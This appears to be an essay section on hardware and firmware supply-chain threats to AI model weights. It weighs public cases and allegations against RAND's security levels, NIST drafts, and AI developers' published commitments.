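In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to Supermicro server motherboards used by about 30 companies. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and US and British officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. *Bloomberg* stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly shown one of the chips. The story is therefore poor evidence that the attack happened.

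The most prominent allegation about an AI accelerator concerns Nvidia's H20, a less powerful chip designed for China to comply with US export rules. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, but published no technical evidence. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely.

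Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, also wrote that building a "kill switch" into a chip would be dangerous because hackers could find and use it. This is a reasonable argument against adding a kill switch, but it doesn't prove that the chips lack one. Much of Nvidia's firmware is closed, so outsiders can't easily check either side's claim.

Both sides also had other interests, since Nvidia wanted to resume selling the chip in China and the Chinese government wanted companies to buy domestic chips. The claim remains an allegation because there is no public evidence of a backdoor.

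The concern about location tracking was better founded. The White House's AI Action Plan, published a week before the summons, recommended exploring location verification for advanced AI chips. A chip that reports its location has one more function that its owner must trust, even if that function is publicly announced and therefore not a backdoor.

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips to catch smugglers. According to its unnamed sources, one shipment had trackers inside the servers themselves. The report did not describe trackers that read data, but if it is accurate, a government has already hidden devices in AI servers on their way to a customer.

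The hostile NVMe drive, the Rowhammer attacks on GPUs, and Eclypsium's demonstration with Nvidia show that an attack can work under stated conditions, but they are little evidence of how often anyone attempts one. Governments have tampered with hardware in the proven cases, and these experiments show what they could gain by doing it to an AI server.

### Why hostile hardware may be a low priority

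Attackers have easier ways to get weights than hostile hardware. In a study of how to protect model weights from theft, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Neither leak required hostile hardware. Someone posted Meta's model online after the company had given it to approved researchers, and Mistral blamed the leak of its model on an employee of an early customer.

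Software attacks can also be cheap. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI in September 2026.

Tampered equipment is only one of the 38 ways to steal weights that RAND lists. Others include stolen passwords, bribery, badly configured systems and forgotten copies of the files. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Spending heavily on checking chips is probably a bad use of money if the operator leaves a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

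Hostile hardware is also inconvenient for the attacker. An attacker may have to alter a chip's design years before a developer installs the chip, without knowing which model it will run. The chip would then need a way to send a very large file out of the data centre. Discovery could end the attacker's access to every customer with the same chip and ruin the supplier.

Malicious firmware avoids some of these problems because an attacker can prepare it later than altered silicon and aim it at one customer. It is therefore the more likely threat, at least for a particular developer. The public cases are consistent with this, since most of those involving computers used altered firmware or implants added after manufacture.

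### Why it may still deserve attention

Cost may not deter a state. RAND points out that once a government has paid to develop a method of attack, it can reuse that method many times at a much lower cost per operation. An estimate of the cost of developing a drive implant from scratch could therefore overstate the cost to an agency that already has one.

Public cases probably also understate the threat. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a lack of known cases is not proof of safety. But secrecy is consistent with either many hidden attacks or very few, so it makes any estimate of the threat less certain without showing how high it should be.

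The AI hardware market has few suppliers, so an attacker who compromises one could reach many customers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the supply chain as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured". It attributes this to intense demand for AI hardware, which has shortened development cycles.

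Large data centres also use many identical parts, so one malicious firmware release could affect thousands of accelerators. Buying from several suppliers makes it less likely that every machine is compromised, but more likely that at least some are. If, for illustration, each supplier independently had a 1% chance of being compromised, a developer with one supplier would have a 1% chance of a problem that affects every machine. With four suppliers, the chance that at least one is compromised would rise to 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, but the chance that all four are would fall to one in 100 million.

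Having more suppliers makes it easier to keep a service running, or to detect altered answers by comparing machines. But it can also make theft more likely, because if each supplier's accelerators hold the whole model, a single hostile supplier could steal it. A developer worried mainly about theft may do better with one carefully checked supplier than with four it can't check properly.

Most developers should probably deal with software, passwords and insiders first. But a developer that expects a leading state to target its weights can't put off hardware security until everything else is finished, because changing suppliers and redesigning a data centre can take years.

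### RAND's five security levels

AI developers and governments often describe weight security on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. Its researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They defined five levels of attacker, estimated which attacks each could carry out, and listed the minimum defences against them. A system's security level (SL) is determined by the strongest class of attacker it can probably resist.

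| Level | Attacker the system should resist | Examples of hardware and supplier measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Security-minded hardware purchasing, and searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware audits and confidential computing |
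| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. At SL3, two levels below SL5, the developer should already monitor the entire supply chain, which RAND takes to include even the air conditioners.

At SL4, a developer should no longer trust general-purpose hardware or software assurances at the points that matter most for security. It should put critical protections in hardware, including a physical limit on how fast data can leave the weight storage. This limit helps even if a drive or accelerator is hostile.

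SL4 also includes confidential computing, where available, and a source-code audit of all hardware. The audit would be difficult for accelerators with closed firmware. A large customer might persuade a manufacturer to show it the code, but a smaller one probably could not.

SL5 adds formal verification of key hardware components, which means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. The developer also keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use, and inspects devices regularly.

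RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. It recommended developing a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights and lets users run the model without being able to copy them. Banks and cloud providers already use similar devices, called hardware security modules, for encryption keys. Building one for a frontier model is much harder because the device must perform all the model's calculations, not just store a small secret.

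The higher levels rely on overlapping defences, with four independent security layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. These layers are hard to keep independent if they all run on the same processor or accelerator, because a single malicious chip could weaken several defences that look separate in a security plan.

Experts disagreed most about these higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The list of SL5 measures is therefore a considered estimate and isn't based on testing a data centre against an attack by such a state.

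The scale also covers only part of the threat from hostile hardware. RAND limited the report to theft, copying and imitation of weights, leaving out integrity and availability although it recognised that they matter. A data centre could therefore meet the goal of SL5 and still run an accelerator that occasionally returned wrong results.

The SL5 Task Force has been developing a standard for SL5, the fifth level on RAND's scale. The standard could turn RAND's brief list into requirements that engineers can design for and test. Starting early makes sense even if no model needs SL5 yet, because RAND expected some of the changes to take years.

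### The July 2026 agenda

In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked specialists which security projects the field should pursue first. They interviewed senior experts and then held a workshop where 14 participants scored the proposals. Seven more experts rated how difficult each project would be. Several members of the team had worked on the 2024 RAND report.

Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance among the projects, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, better sharing of information about threats and incidents, and permission systems for AI agents. A tamper-proof module for weights ranked eighth.

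Neither hardware project reached the top ten for cost-effectiveness. That ranking combined importance with the effort required and how much others were already doing, so a project could rank low because it is difficult or already has support, rather than because experts consider it a poor defence. An online collection of security resources came first, probably because it is easy to build.

No project in either top ten is specifically about finding malicious firmware or confirming that a chip matches its design, although broader projects on auditing and standards could include this work. The experts wanted developers to rely more on secure hardware, but they put less emphasis on checking whether that hardware can be trusted.

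The rankings come from a small group, so a difference of a few places doesn't mean much. Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing and could benefit from some of the recommendations. One of these, standards for red-teaming (in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses), ranked second for cost-effectiveness. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

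### What US standards cover

In May 2026, NIST published SP 800-234, its security guidance for high-performance computers, which include supercomputers that train AI models. The guidance is built on "the moderate baseline defined in NIST SP 800-53B" and "tailors 60 security controls" (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). A control is a security requirement, such as restricting who can log in.

NIST's moderate baseline is for systems whose failure would cause serious harm, and its high baseline is for systems whose failure would cause severe or catastrophic harm. Operators can add stronger measures, but the guidance is a weak starting point for protecting a frontier model that a leading state wants to steal. By comparison, RAND's SL4 includes compliance with the US government's high-level standard for cloud services.

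*High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), the public draft of SP 800-234, gives only one piece of guidance specific to accelerators, which is that operators should clear each user's data from an accelerator before giving it to the next user. This prevents one customer from reading another's leftover weights, but doesn't address a hostile accelerator that copies weights while they are in use.

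The draft also applied a general integrity-check requirement to system firmware, but it did not add guidance on hostile drives, DMA or the IOMMU. It added nothing specific to high-performance computing to its 12 supply-chain controls. Those controls still apply in their standard form, but an operator would have to work out how to use them for accelerators.

The draft called regular integrity checks of an entire large file system infeasible. This is reasonable for a supercomputer with vast amounts of changing data, but it shouldn't discourage an operator from checking model weights, which takes only a few minutes.

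NIST's July 2026 draft on AI data centres discusses hardware threats much more directly. Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware tampering among the most significant threats and name storage controllers, GPUs, network cards and management controllers. They also warn that states may put backdoors in servers and accelerators.

However, their draft covers only "the security of the computing environment in AI data centers". They place the supply chain "beyond the scope of this document" and leave it to a related project, so the draft describes the threat from hostile suppliers without giving operators a detailed way to deal with it.

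| Subject | SP 800-234, 2025 draft | AI data centre draft, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | Different storage systems may need different protection for stored data | Names storage controllers' firmware as a threat |
| Accelerators | Clear data between users | Warns of leftover data and Rowhammer |
| Other firmware | Check the integrity of system firmware | Describes attacks on management controllers and motherboard firmware |
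| Hardware suppliers | Standard controls with no specific additions | Describes the threat but leaves the supply chain to other work |

Guo and Tomlinson recommend hardware roots of trust, confidential computing and zero trust, in which every user and device must repeatedly prove it has permission, as defences. They expect zero trust to stop an attacker from stealing a model even if one component is compromised. This is too optimistic if that component is an accelerator, which already has permission to read the weights.

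They also acknowledge that the field lacks established standards for AI data centres. The AI Action Plan called for such standards in July 2025, and a year later NIST was still analysing threats and gaps. The plan also called for AI infrastructure free of hardware and software from foreign adversaries. Excluding those suppliers removes one source of risk, but it does not address an American drive that someone altered in transit.

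### What developers have promised

Developers' published safety policies commit them to protecting weights but contain few details about hardware. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic included hardware procurement among the measures for its ASL-3 security standard and aimed to use only trusted hardware. The policy did not set separate requirements for drives, accelerators or firmware.

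The same standard did not cover state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company with new methods of attack. Anthropic was open about this limit, but these are the attackers most likely to tamper with hardware. An outsider therefore couldn't treat compliance with ASL-3 as evidence that the company had planned for a hostile accelerator.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework used RAND's levels and recommended up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. It adopted the goals of each level but not RAND's list of measures, so engineers can choose better defences as technology changes. The SL4 recommendation therefore doesn't commit the company to auditing its accelerators' source code.

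OpenAI was more specific in a 2024 proposal for secure AI infrastructure. It wanted GPUs to prove their identity and integrity, and weights to stay encrypted until they reached the GPU. But OpenAI was calling on the industry to develop this technology and had not promised to meet these requirements itself. The design also still depended on the GPU being trustworthy.

Developers may have stronger protections that they don't publish, and it is sensible to keep some details secret. But in their public commitments, they could at least state whether they assume their drives, accelerators and firmware are trustworthy. Customers and regulators could then judge whether that assumption is reasonable given the attackers the developers expect to face.

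Cybersecurity News recommends that buyers check that GPUs are genuine and their firmware is intact when they arrive, and check again between customers. It also advises them to require suppliers to list the hardware, firmware and drivers in their products. An operator could use this list to quickly find every server that has a component with a newly discovered fault, but it wouldn't reveal a malicious function that the supplier had left out.
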